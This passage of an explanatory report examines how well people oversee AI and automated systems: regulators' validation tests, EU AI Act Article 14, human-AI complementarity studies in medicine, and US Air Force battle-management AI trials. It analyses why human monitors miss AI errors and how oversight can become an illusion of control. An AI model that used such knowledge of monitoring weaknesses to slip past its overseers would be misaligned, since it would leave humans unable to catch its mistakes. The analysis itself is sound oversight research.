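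Testing people is harder still, because engineers can run a thousand identical copies of a program but can't copy an operator. Testing one operator in a thousand emergencies doesn't solve the problem, because that operator would no longer be typical.

The regulators' best reply is that they don't use these tests to prove that errors are rare. The FDA describes human factors validation as mainly qualitative. The test is meant to find which part of the interface causes errors so that the manufacturer can fix it, and explicitly not to measure how often they occur. The FDA gives priority to the severity of the possible harm because it considers the probability of a user's error very hard to determine. Human factors verification and validation is one of twelve elements in the NRC's review model, alongside analyses of the operators' tasks, reviews of past accidents and monitoring after the plant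 opens. The person also doesn't have to provide all of the safety. If tests and engineering analysis show that a machine fails once in 10,000 uses, and people miss at most 18 per cent of its failures, then at most about 2 uses in 100,000 end in an undetected failure.

That reply is convincing for a pump with a well-understood mechanism and a low failure rate, but less so for the head-scan tool in the opening section, which missed 10 of 50 bleeds. Even if 15 radiologists each caught a planted miss, the upper bound on the combined miss rate of tool and radiologist would be 3.6 per cent of bleeds, or nearly 2 in 50. The calculation also assumes that planted failures are as easy to notice as real ones. Engineers can list most of the ways a pump might fail and plant each of them, but they may not know what an AI tool's next error will look like.

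The reply also doesn't fully cover the nuclear case, because the NRC does use validation to check numbers. A plant's risk analysis includes estimates of how often operators will fail to carry out important actions, and the NRC expects the applicant to validate the assumptions behind them. If the analysis assumes one failure in 1,000, ten successful crews can show that the action is possible in the time available, but the upper bound on the failure rate is still 26 per cent. Timing the crews gives more information than counting successes, since crews that need 6 of the 30 minutes available have more margin than crews that need 29. But a crew that misdiagnoses the accident may never start the action, and the times of crews that diagnosed it correctly don't show how often that will happen.

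### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. It requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use, including with suitable human-machine interface tools. Gaube and colleagues describe this oversight as a way to reduce the risks that remain despite technical safeguards.

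As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the overseer to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a stop button or a similar procedure.

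For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, the article also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Exceptions are possible in policing, migration, border control and asylum. As with Skitka's pairs of students, the benefit of a second person depends on the two people making independent errors.

Article 14 lists what the provider must enable an overseer to do, but it doesn't set a detection rate the overseer must reach or a number of participants, or require a test with planted errors. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand. A provider could include the overseer in those tests, but the Act doesn't require it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.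 For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, the provider assesses its own compliance, without an outside body.

Checking that a system has a stop button is much easier than showing that an overseer will recognise when to press it. A warning about automation bias would help to satisfy the second item on the list, but a similar warning did not help Skitka's students notice the events that their aid had missed. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but don't have the power to prevent it.

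Technical standards could make the duty more precise. If a provider follows a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the Act, including one on human oversight, but they missed the original deadline of April 2025. At the end of 2025, no harmonised standard for Article 14 was in place.

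The Commission cited the delay in the standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties, most of which were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force in July 2026 and moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU product-safety law. The standards bodies could use the extra time to specify a test in which overseers face planted errors, with a minimum number of people and a limit on missed errors. Without such a test, a provider could argue that its system complies with Article 14 without having measured how often its overseers catch a mistake.

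## Does a person with AI decide better than either alone?

Many researchers use "complementarity" to mean synergy, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it by comparing the errors of the person, the AI and the pair on the same dataset. Using the same dataset matters because a pair given easier cases could make fewer errors without gaining anything from working together.

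Many studies don't measure how well the AI performs alone. Suppose doctors diagnose 75 per cent of cases correctly without a tool and 82 per cent with it, while the tool alone gets 88 per cent right. A study that compared only the first two figures would report a success, even though the tool was more accurate without the doctors. Researchers use the term "augmentation" for an improvement over the person alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) points out that this can be the right measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. Otherwise, an organisation could use either the person or the AI alone, whichever is better.

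### How many good overrides make up for a bad one?

Suppose an AI gives the right answer in 90 per cent of cases. A reviewer replaces a share a of its wrong answers with right ones, and a share b of its right answers with wrong ones. Then:

team accuracy = 0.9(1 − b) + 0.1a

The AI alone is right 90 per cent of the time, so the reviewer helps only if the share of wrong answers she corrects is more than nine times the share of right answers she spoils. If she corrects half of the wrong answers and spoils 5 per cent of the right ones, the team is right 90.5 per cent of the time. If she spoils 8 per cent, the team is right 87.8 per cent of the time, which is worse than the AI alone. In 1,000 cases, she corrects 50 of the AI's 100 mistakes at either rate, but she adds 45 new mistakes at the first rate and 72 at the second.

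Correcting half of the mistakes may be optimistic. In an experiment described in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people correctly overrode wrong AI advice 40 per cent of the time, and the rate was about the same when the advice came with an explanation. At that rate, a reviewer of an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time would lower accuracy overall if she changed more than about 4.4 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones.

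The more accurate the AI, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. If the AI is right in a share q of cases, a/b has to exceed q/(1 − q), which is 4 for an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time and 99 for one that is right 99 per cent. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a general version of this, assuming that the pair never abandons an answer on which both agree. If the AI is more accurate than the person, the pair beats both if, and only if, the person's correct overrides outnumber her wrong ones. If the person is more accurate, the AI has to correct her more often than it misleads her.

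These calculations treat all errors as equally harmful. If the errors the reviewer corrects are twice as harmful as those she introduces, *a* needs to be only 4.5 times *b*, and even the reviewer who spoils 8 per cent of the right answers is worth having.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

A simple way to measure appropriate reliance is to count how often people accept wrong advice (over-reliance) and reject right advice (under-reliance). But a person who accepts a wrong answer might have given the same answer without the AI. Researchers can check this by asking for her answer first, then showing her the advice and letting her change her mind. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance from behaviour, and 20 of them used a procedure of this kind. It allows researchers to calculate two rates:

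- Relative AI reliance is how often a person who started with a wrong answer switches to the AI's right one.
- Relative self-reliance is how often a person who started with the right answer keeps it when the AI is wrong.

Campagner and colleagues report the counts needed to calculate both rates in seven clinical studies. In one, radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans with advice from a simulated AI. In another, 21 endoscopists diagnosed colorectal lesions in 504 video clips with a real AI tool. The table shows the accuracy in these two studies and the rates calculated from the counts.

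| | Knee MRI | Colorectal video |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone, correct | 76% | 77% |
| AI alone, correct | 80% | 73% |
| Doctors with AI, correct | 77% | 80% |
| Relative AI reliance | 16% | 77% |
| Relative self-reliance | 91% | 64% |
| AI's wrong answers corrected (a) | 66% | 42% |
| AI's right answers spoiled (b) | 20% | 5.5% |
| a divided by b | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| Ratio needed to beat the AI | 4.1 | 2.7 |

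The radiologists corrected a much larger share of the AI's mistakes than the endoscopists did, but only the endoscopists did better with the AI than either they or the AI did alone. The radiologists rarely changed their minds because of the AI, which kept them from adopting its mistakes but also its right answers. They would have done better by accepting every answer it gave. An evaluator who tested both groups only with planted AI errors would have ranked the radiologists higher.

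Simpler measures of reliance can't reveal this. The agreement fraction is how often the person's decision matches the AI's advice, whether or not the advice is right. The switch fraction has at least two definitions. Raees and Papangelis define it as the share of all decisions that people change after seeing the advice, while *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as how often people adopt the advice when they initially disagree with it. The radiologists' switch fraction is 5 per cent by the first definition and 13 per cent by the second, but neither figure shows whether they were right to switch.

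*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two sources of loss. People may rely on the AI too much or too little overall, or they may fail to distinguish the cases where they should rely on it from those where they shouldn't. The two problems need different remedies. A hospital can instruct doctors to follow an AI tool more often, but doctors who can't tell which of its answers are wrong will also follow more of its mistakes.

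Such rates may not hold in a workplace, for two reasons. First, the participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Second, asking people to answer before they see the AI's result may make them defer to it less, since someone who has committed to a diagnosis may be reluctant to abandon it. Doctors at a hospital that shows the AI's result immediately might defer to it more.

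### What the experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They measured differences in Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

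The pairs fell short by 0.27 in decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, but came out ahead by 0.19 in creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. Only 34 results were for creation tasks, too few to rule out a true gain of zero, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. The pairs beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One set of experiments used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy for different tasks. The AI correctly classified 73 per cent of bird images, people 81 per cent and the pairs 90 per cent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored only 55 per cent and the pairs 69 per cent.

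Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Another reason is that a more accurate AI leaves a reviewer fewer errors to correct and more right answers to overturn by mistake. In over 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision, so a poor decision-maker could reject good advice.

The seven clinical studies followed the same pattern. Doctors working with the AI beat both the doctors alone and the AI alone in three of them, and in all three the doctors alone were more accurate than the AI. Campagner and colleagues call the other four a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes people's willingness to correct it. Their own counts fit this explanation poorly, because the doctors lost more by trusting themselves too much than by trusting the AI too much. In those four studies combined, doctors who started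 with a wrong answer kept it 66 per cent of the time when the AI was right, while those who started with the right answer gave it up only 14 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong.

The average is a poor guide to any particular system, because the results varied far more than chance would explain. It may also slightly understate how well the pairs did. If a person and an AI are equally good, one will usually score higher by luck, and the pair is then compared with that higher score. This can't explain much of the loss where the AI was clearly better than the person.

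Most of the systems in these experiments were not generative AI, so the result might have been out of date when it appeared. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pairs again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35. Without outlying experiments, the shortfall was 0.20. Results tended to be better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but those experiments may have differed in other ways.

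AI agents found the papers and extracted the data for this update, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. The larger weakness is that most of the experiments did not measure the AI alone, so only 54 of the 451 that compared pairs with people alone could be used to test for complementarity. The update also included only peer-reviewed papers, so it probably missed the newest models.

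Some recent teams do achieve complementarity. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people used advice from a language model and a conventional ordering algorithm to decide how much stock to order. They scored about 10 per cent higher than the better of two pairings, a person with the algorithm and the language model with the algorithm. Every condition included the algorithm, so the experiment shows that the person and the language model complemented each other, but not how either would have done without it.

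### Reading medical images

Medical imaging is a good field for testing complementarity, because a biopsy or later scans can often establish the right answer. In a typical multi-reader study, several doctors read the same images twice, once with the AI and once without. A gap of several weeks between readings helps them forget the cases, and half the doctors start with the AI so that practice doesn't favour either condition. The AI can also read the same images alone, so researchers can compare the doctors alone, the AI alone and the two together.

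When 20 radiologists read the same 200 scans, their readings are not independent, just as repeated trials on one operator are not. The analysis has to allow for differences between scans as well as between radiologists. If the scans happened to be unusually easy for the AI, adding more radiologists wouldn't help much.

Researchers often measure accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a doctor rates a randomly chosen image with disease as more suspicious than a randomly chosen image without it. Patients' treatment also depends on how suspicious an image must be before the doctor acts, and the AUC doesn't measure this cut-off. An AI could therefore raise doctors' AUC while also making them call back too many healthy patients.

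The mix of cases is also artificial. Only about five or six women in 1,000 have a cancer detected at a typical breast screening, so a study with a realistic mix would need thousands of images to include a few dozen cancers. Researchers therefore add many more cancers, which can make doctors more willing to report one. The doctors also know that their answers won't affect a patient.

Studies have found that radiologists can rely on AI too little or too much. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists AI predictions for chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The researchers concluded that assigning a case to either the AI or a radiologist alone would usually be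 better than having a radiologist decide with AI help.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found the opposite problem, with radiologists relying too much on AI suggestions. They showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists classified 82 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent. A hospital can't tell from either study whether its own radiologists will rely on a tool too much or too little.

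The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the AI group, software scored each woman's risk. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with the software's marks to help them. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the number of readings by 44 per cent.

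Finding more cancers isn't necessarily better for patients, because some would never have caused harm. In 2026, the MASAI researchers therefore reported interval cancers, which are found between screenings and include cancers that the screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result was enough to show that screening with AI was not worse by more than the trial's preset margin. This is much stronger evidence than a reader study provides, although it doesn't show whether fewer women will die.

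The MASAI trial did not test for complementarity, because it had no group in which the AI decided alone. It compared two ways of organising the work, which was the choice the screening programme faced. The AI group's success may owe as much to using the AI to decide which mammograms needed a second reader as to the advice the radiologists saw.

### When the person alone gets worse

The comparison with a person alone assumes that her unaided skill stays the same, but using AI may change it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced a tool for detecting polyps. In the three months before the tool arrived, 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In the three months after, the share was 22.4 per cent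 among colonoscopies done without the tool. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The decline fits Bainbridge's argument about fading skills, but the study can't show that the AI caused it. The study had no comparison centres without AI, and the patients before and after may have differed. The centres also did many more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with the tool, the doctors found adenomas in about 25 per cent of patients in that period, a lower rate than they had achieved before without it. This suggests that something besides lost skill had changed. Three months is also too short to tell whether the decline would last.

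If the decline is real, comparing the doctors with and without AI in the second period would overstate the tool's benefit. Part of the difference between 22 per cent without AI and 25 per cent with it would only make up for skill that the doctors had lost by using the tool. A hospital that wants to know what its doctors can do when the tool fails also has to keep testing them without it.

### Testing teams instead of models

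Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that AI developers should report both how a model performs alone and how well people work with it. They worry that benchmarks which set AI against people steer developers towards replacing workers. As a first test, they propose comparing four ways of fixing real faults in open-source programs: a programmer alone, an AI alone, the two working together in real time, and the two taking turns. The programmers would also solve problems unaided before and after, which could reveal the kind of decline the Polish study reported.

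*From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) proposes measuring a team's readiness to work together from logs of the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision. One measure counts avoidable errors, where the team was wrong although the person or the AI had been right. In the knee MRI study, at least one of the two was right in 95 per cent of decisions, while the team was right in 77 per cent. This gap shows that the radiologists and the AI often made different mistakes, though no team could be expected to close it completely.

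Another of Lee's measures, the reliance slope, is how often a person accepts right advice minus how often she accepts wrong advice. When there are only two possible answers, this equals a − b. A team can have a higher slope than another and still be less accurate. A reviewer who corrects 90 per cent of the AI's mistakes and spoils 20 per cent of its right answers has a slope of 0.7, while one who corrects 50 per cent and spoils 5 per cent has a slope of 0.45. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, the first team is right 81 per cent of the time and the second 90.5 per cent. Evaluators therefore need to read the slope together with team accuracy, which Lee also includes.

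These measures require information that a workplace may not record. If a radiologist sees the AI's result as soon as she opens a scan, she gives no first answer of her own to record. The right answer may also become known only months later, or never. Lee suggests estimating some measures from samples of cases, or from signals such as how often people disagree with the AI. Sampling is safer because people can disagree equally often without being equally right, as radiologists B and C did in the opening section, where only B was right to disagree with the tool.

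The main objection to testing teams is that human studies are slow and expensive, while benchmarks are quick and cheap. MASAI began enrolling women in 2021 and reported interval cancers in 2026, when the software it tested was already years old. Kulveit and colleagues accept the objection and propose three tiers of testing. Developers would screen every model on its own, use simulated people to try out ways for people and AI to work together, and save tests with real participants mainly for systems close to deployment. They admit that simulated people probably show too little bias and fatigue, which makes them a poor guide to how many errors a tired reviewer will miss.

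When a new version of the AI arrives, an evaluator can update part of a team test without testing people again. Running the new version alone on the old cases gives its accuracy, which determines how large the ratio of a (the share of the AI's mistakes a reviewer corrects) to b (the share of its right answers she spoils) must be for her to help. If accuracy rises from 90 to 95 per cent, the required ratio rises from 9 to 19. A reviewer who still corrects half of the mistakes and spoils 5 per cent of the right answers would then lower accuracy to about 92.8 per cent, although she slightly improved on the old version. Her rates may also change, because the remaining mistakes could be harder to spot, and measuring that requires a new test with people.

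## What have military trials of human-machine teams shown?

Armed forces used automated weapons in combat long before testers agreed on how to judge people and machines as a team. The best early evidence comes from inquiries into accidents. More recent trials have tested AI planning tools in simulated battles, but most of their published results compare the software with people instead of measuring how well the two perform together.

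### Patriot and Vincennes

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, crews of US Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, and both of its crew died. The second was a US Navy F/A-18, shot down on 2 April, and its pilot died.

A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew queried the aircraft's electronic identification system, got no reply and had about a minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system. It covered general types of threat but not how to identify false alarms. The board also considered the software's criteria for such missiles too broad for the threat in Iraq. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified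 the Tornado as its flight path changed.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, which people can't keep up with. In Iraq, however, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a very rare misclassification could kill somebody. The board wanted operators to have more involvement and control, which it said would require changes to the software, displays and training.

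A pre-war evaluation that scored crews on speed and on how often they followed the system's classification would have given them high marks for the behaviour that led to the Tornado's loss.

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but members of the crew, under stress, reported a military aircraft descending towards the ship. The investigators suggested that the large displays should show whether an aircraft is climbing or descending. Cohen, in Small Wars Journal, presents both this case and the Tornado as examples of trusting a system too much, and misdates them to 1984 and 2006. That description fits the Tornado much better than Flight 655, whose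 passengers might have lived if the crew had relied on the recorded data.

### What defence testers proposed to measure

In 2000 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began holding workshops on performance metrics for intelligent systems. A related NIST working group rated unmanned vehicles by the difficulty of their missions, the difficulty of their surroundings and how little help they needed from people. Evaluators can measure that help at the interface, for example by counting how often an operator intervenes. But a low count may mean that the vehicle is performing well or that the operator has stopped watching it.

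In a 2021 briefing from the Institute for Defense Analyses, *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, Wojton, Vickers and colleagues proposed a broader framework. They count a machine as a teammate only if it pursues the same goal as the person, affects the situation and coordinates its actions with the person's. They call a machine that only completes assigned functions a tool.

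In one of their examples, a drone looks for survivors in a collapsed building, a robot pulls them out and a medic treats them. The framework divides the measures into three groups:

- Capability is what the team brings to the task, such as the medic's training and the drone's sensors.
- Interaction is how the members work together, such as whether the drone's reports are accurate and whether the medic steps in when it searches the wrong place.
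- Performance is the result, such as how many survivors reach the medic and how quickly.

Much of the interaction can be measured at the interface. But Wojton and colleagues also want testers to assess the machine's algorithms as well as the person's attention and judgement, which requires looking inside the machine. They warn that mission outcomes alone can't reveal a team's weaknesses, because a team may succeed even if one member performs badly. This is sound advice, but they go too far in claiming that the framework shows whether a team is "effective in general, not just effective during the observed task". Thirty measurements of one rescue describe only that rescue, so testers would also have to vary the building, the crew and the faults to generalise.

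The Pentagon issued a manual on the operational testing of AI in December 2024. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed, with guidance for earlier stages of development. It lists human-machine teaming and calibrated trust (trust that matches the system's actual reliability) among the areas to test. It also explains that AI test results generalise poorly because a small change in the input can greatly change the output, the model may be too complex to inspect, and developers may alter the system soon after the test. Its proposed remedies also extend beyond the interface, and include involving testers from the start and using mathematical proofs alongside trials. The first edition leaves problems specific to generative AI to later editions.

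### Eight seconds against sixteen minutes

In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of trials called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each two-week sprint, programmers from several companies and a military team build AI tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. The battle managers then try the tools in a simulated battle. Most of the tools perform one assigned function, so Wojton and colleagues would probably not count them as teammates.

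The first sprint, in April 2025, did publish a result for people and software together. The tools recommended actions that were possible and permitted in a given situation, from an attack to a rescue. Battle managers worked through one scenario without the tools and then through similar ones with them. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an article by an Air Force public affairs writer, reports that the average decision time with the tools was about a seventh of the time without them. But everyone used the tools second, so some of the gain may have come from practice. In the medical reader studies, half of the doctors start with the AI to avoid this problem.

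The second sprint, in July, was about choosing a weapon for each target. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force recalled that the software took about eight seconds to generate 10 options, while people took 16 minutes to generate three. Not all of the software's options were viable. Claude gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor recommended for cloudy weather. He expected that people would have to check the options for the foreseeable future.

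Other figures for this sprint are hard to reconcile with Claude's. His timings make the software 120 times as fast as people, but *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) quotes Colonel John Ohlund, a leader of the trials, as saying 16 times. Ten options against three is about three times as many, but *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (U.S. Department of War, 2025) reports 30 times. The figures may describe different tools or different ways of counting, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

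The eight seconds also don't include the time a person needs to check the options. If an officer spends four minutes comparing ten options, he or she finishes about four times as fast as people who take 16 minutes to write their own, not 120 times as fast.

Checking becomes harder as the number of options grows. The U.S. Department of War reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At ten seconds per solution, an officer would need almost 17 hours to check one tool's solutions. The tools ranked their recommendations, so the officer could look at only the first few, but then the accuracy of those few matters most. The department reports only that the software was about as accurate as people, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

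### 97 per cent against 48 per cent

In the third sprint, in September 2025, the tools planned whole courses of action, including routes, fuel and supporting forces. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that software could generate a plan in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. Of the best tool's plans, 97 per cent were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people made.

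This compares the best of several tools with people as a group. The winner's score in any such contest is probably partly due to luck. If six equally good tools each had an 80 per cent chance of producing a viable plan, and judges scored 20 plans from each, the highest score would average about 91 per cent. Luck can't explain a gap of 49 percentage points, but the Air Force would need to test the winning tool on new problems to find out how good it is.

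The number of plans also matters, but Henley doesn't give it. If 29 out of 30 plans were viable, which rounds to 97 per cent, the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on the failure rate would be about 15 per cent.

The best tool also depended on human preparation. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Ohlund said that people and software had received the same briefing documents, about 20 pages that included the commander's aims and tables of how likely each weapon was to defeat a given target. The company behind the best tool had standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into a form its software could use. The tool's time of under a minute doesn't include this work. If new intelligence arrived in a different format during a battle, somebody might have to repeat part of the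 work before the tool could produce a sound plan.

The human participants had to remember what they had read, under deliberate time pressure, and many of the problems were unfamiliar to them. Most had trained for Air Force air operations, but some tasks involved other kinds of operation, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship or investigating a strange electromagnetic signal. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants also used unclassified substitutes for the networks and data they knew.

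The 48 per cent figure comes from people working outside their specialities, so it is a poor estimate of how an experienced team would plan an ordinary airstrike. Ohlund wanted realistic conditions, and officers do face unfamiliar problems under pressure in war. The scenarios were new to the tools too. Separate scores for familiar and unfamiliar problems would show how much of the gap came from the choice of tasks.

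Henley also doesn't say who decided whether a plan was viable, or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. If they knew, their opinion of AI could have influenced the scores. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so staff added effects such as closed airfields by hand. A tool might handle a closed airfield and still recommend an infrared weapon in cloud, so the 97 per cent figure doesn't show that developers had solved the problem Claude described.

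### Could the officers reject a bad plan?

The main figures from the third sprint are for software working alone and people working alone. Ohlund said that people would still make the final decisions, but the published figures don't show how good those decisions were. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of the outputs "80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. She came to trust the system more during the sprint, but that doesn't show whether she could identify what its outputs lacked.

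What an officer's review adds depends on three rates:

viable share of approved plans = v(1 − f) / [v(1 − f) + (1 − v)(1 − c)]

Here v is the share of the tool's plans that are viable, c is the share of unviable plans the officer rejects, and f is the share of viable plans she rejects by mistake. Suppose 70 per cent of a tool's plans are viable. If she rejects 80 per cent of the unviable plans and 10 per cent of the viable ones, 91 per cent of the plans she approves are viable. If she rejects 10 per cent of both, the share stays at 70 per cent, and her review only reduces the number of plans.

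False alarms may do less harm in reviewing military plans than in medical diagnosis. An officer who rejects a good plan can often take the next one on the list, whereas a doctor who rejects a correct answer replaces it with a wrong one. The officer's review can therefore help even if she is quite strict, as long as she is more likely to reject a bad plan than a good one.

The 48 per cent figure is a reason to doubt that she would. People who produced unviable plans about half the time may have had trouble recognising the same faults in a plan from the software. But finding a flaw in somebody else's plan can be easier than writing a good one under pressure, so the figure isn't conclusive. Testers could find out by adding plans with known faults to the list, such as a route that needs more fuel than the aircraft carries. They could then count how many faulty and how many sound plans the officers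 rejected. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports such a test.

Planted faults would also help in interpreting Ohlund's statement that his team observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant outputs. The organisers monitored the software for hallucinations, but without knowing how many planted ones they would have noticed, nobody can tell how likely they were to miss real ones.

### Several tools in a chain

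In May 2026 the Air Force combined the functions from the first three sprints in a larger experiment called MASH. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that each simulation linked three tools from different teams. One tool identified possible actions, another matched them with weapons or other capabilities, and the third turned the matches into full plans.

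Links of this kind let errors accumulate. According to Breaking Defense, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. If software performed each step with 97 per cent accuracy, the errors were independent and nobody corrected them, about 67 per cent of plans would be free of error. People might catch many errors between steps, or they might accept an early mistake because the later steps were consistent with it. Testing each tool separately wouldn't show which happened.

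The published results of MASH don't show it either. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley), an officer recalls that a week earlier one task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool they could complete five or six in that time. But the team had also practised for a week, while programmers changed the software in response to operators' comments. The analysis of the data was still under way when DefenseScoop published its article.

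Operators in MASH also served as evaluators, with the programmers sitting directly behind them. This is a quick way to improve a tool, but it would be a weak final test. Operators who have helped to shape a tool know its quirks better than the officers who will receive it later, and may want it to succeed. For the same reason, the US nuclear regulator keeps people who took part in earlier evaluations out of a control room's validation.

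Another DASH sprint followed in July 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes runs with and without the companies' tools. Software measured the decision process during these runs and gave operators and developers immediate feedback, and specialists analysed the operators' workload. Elizabeth Frost, who led the laboratory's part of the sprint, concluded that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's cognitive resources. The article gives no workload scores, and lower scores could also mean that the operators did less checking.

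### Judging the interaction or the fit

Cohen wants evaluators to treat the interaction between person and AI as the basic unit of testing. They would measure how well each interprets the other's contributions, how quickly they detect and correct errors in reasoning together, and whether their decisions improve over time. He cites the US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, which killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after a fast-moving intelligence process misidentified a vehicle. He argues that failures can come from how people interpret information and act on it under time pressure, as well as from bad data.

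Cohen presents DASH in Small Wars Journal as a model for bringing AI developers and researchers together. The sprints do this well, but their published results include little evidence of how well people detect the software's errors, which he treats as essential.

Cohen accepts that realistic tests with people cost too much to repeat for every new model. He suggests identifying thresholds at which a better model is likely to change how people work with it, and testing again when a model reaches one. But finding those thresholds would require tests with people. A small gain in accuracy could also matter more than developers expect if errors become rare enough for users to stop looking for them.

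*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a commentary from the US Army War College, says the main problem is that some of the AI's answers can't be checked against a known right answer. Testers can show a classifier pictures of known vehicles and count its errors, but they can't do the same with a prediction of what an enemy commander intends. Even the outcome may not show whether the AI's answer was good, because the best available plan may still fail and a plan based on a chance correlation may succeed.

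Pfaff therefore proposes judging the "cognitive fit" between the whole human-machine system and its environment. Representational fit means that the system detects the relevant information and presents it intelligibly. Inferential fit means that people and software together produce plausible explanations that suit the situation. Adaptive fit means that those explanations support timely decisions and that feedback leads the team to revise its view. Commanders would assess all three in every decision cycle and watch for signs that the team's understanding was diverging from events.

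This would suit the problems Ohlund plans for future sprints, which have no perfect answer. But Pfaff gives no scale for any of the three kinds of fit and doesn't say what level is good enough, so two commanders could watch the same staff and disagree. Testers can also check much of a plan directly, such as whether an aircraft has enough fuel or a sensor works in cloud, even when nobody can know whether the plan is the best one. The case for using fit is therefore strongest for the parts of a plan that such checks can't settle.

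Pfaff compares a well-fitted team to a predator, which needs to catch only enough prey to survive. That tolerance for error may be reasonable for a staff that explores many plans and can abandon most of them, but it would be a poor standard for a Patriot crew, because a single mistake can kill a friendly pilot.

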